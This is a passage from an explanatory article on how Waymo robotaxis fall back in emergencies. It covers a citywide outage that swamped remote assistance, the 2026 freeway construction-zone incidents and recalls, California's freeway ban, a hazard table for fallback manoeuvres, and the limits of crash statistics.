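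The same event can also cut the cars off from the remote assistants. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo does not mention the network failure and attributes the delays to the backlog of requests. Some cars also blocked other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. If the system linked the requests, an assistant could answer a question about a dark junction once for every car arriving there.

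During the outage, Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional outages so that cars could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

Fewer requests should shorten queues, but they also reduce the number of human checks. Waymo has called the original confirmation rule a precaution from its early deployment. Its account does not include how often an assistant's answer differed from what the car would have done, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the rule provided. If the cars were nearly always right, most requests were false alarms, and the delay they caused depended on how many arrived together.

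More decisive cars also need to understand people directing traffic, as police did at some junctions during the outage. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 because they could fail to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had already fixed this in software. There is no evidence that the change after the outage caused the problem.

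### Waymo's freeway incidents of 2026

On a freeway, stopping in a lane can cause a crash, and a construction closure may leave no safe shoulder to pull onto. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April in which its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

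According to the report, the cars in the May cases failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first would be a failure to detect the zone or to understand it. The second resembles the Cruise case, because in both a manoeuvre meant to reduce one risk led to another. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be in one. It also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a zone. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

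The problem returned in the autumn, with Rivers reporting eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused collisions or injuries. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. In a separate incident, the highway patrol was holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock when a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass. The most likely explanation is that the car detected the police vehicles but did not infer that they were holding back traffic.

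California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The state found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited the cars' repeated entries into zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The restriction remains until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then paused freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

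A second recall of the same 4,488 vehicles covers the closed lanes. As of 30 November, Waymo had no software fix and was keeping the cars off freeways instead. This restriction is comparable to a satellite receiver marking its position as unavailable, and it is the fallback that depends least on the car's perception, though passengers lose a faster route. The spring recall report mentions no VLM, and neither KQED nor Rivers attributes the autumn incidents to one.

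An alarm helps only if the response to it is adequate. In May 2026, Waymo recalled cars for a problem that a perfect flood detector would not have fixed. The cars could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping, even though the water might be too deep to cross. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) warns that a car entering such water could lose control.

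### A hazard analysis for the fallback

A designer should analyse each fallback as a manoeuvre with its own hazards, starting from the fault that triggers it. If a car pulls over because its tracking has failed, the designer can't assume that tracking will find a clear path to the kerb.

| Fallback | What it relies on | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | working brakes | another vehicle hits the car from behind, or the car blocks an ambulance |
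| Pull over | a correct map, a clear path and nobody under the car | the car drags or hits someone |
| Wait for a remote answer | a connection and a free assistant | a queue leaves many cars standing in the road |
| Slow down and continue | a road that is safe at low speed | the car enters deep water or reaches workers |
| Withdraw the fleet from an area | open roads and enough places to park | the cars add traffic where emergency crews need to pass |

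The order of these options has to depend on the situation. After hitting a person, a car should normally stay still, even if it blocks a lane. At a dark junction with no sign of a collision, standing still for seven minutes may be worse than crossing slowly. AESOP's method of keeping fallbacks reachable while a model generates its answer would not determine which option is right, because its proof holds only if the listed safe regions are safe.

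The analysis also has to cover the whole fleet. A region that is safe for one car may not have room for 50, and a remote team that can help ten cars at once may face several hundred requests. Under new state rules, emergency officials can require a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Such an order could save firefighters time, but many cars would then have to find a way out at the same time.

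Testing one car at one dark junction would miss these effects, so a company could simulate the loss of power, mobile service and several main roads at once. It could then measure how many cars stop, for how long, and whether an ambulance can still get through. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after such a blackout, regulators should require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. The California DMV now requires companies to report when driverless vehicles become immobilised, which could provide data for these simulations.

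### How much Waymo's crash record settles

According to Rivers, Waymo says its robotaxis are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If the true difference is anywhere near that large, replacing the robotaxis with ordinary taxis because of these incidents could well lead to more serious crashes.

The closure incidents were also rare. Waymo said in May that its cars passed through more than 10,000 construction zones a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that pace, 11 incidents in 40 days would be about one in 36,000 passes. The rate on freeways was probably higher, because the total also includes construction zones on city streets.

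But a crash rate leaves out some of the harm a fallback can do, such as blocking an ambulance for ten minutes or passing close to a road worker at speed. None of the 11 autumn incidents led to a collision, but that is weak reassurance. Even if the incidents were independent, the result would be consistent with a collision risk of up to 24% per incident.

Citywide emergencies also make up very little of a fleet's driving, so an excellent record is good evidence about ordinary driving but not about how the fleet would handle an earthquake. To judge the fallbacks, regulators would also need to know how often cars use each one, how long they stay stopped, and how many are stopped at the same time.
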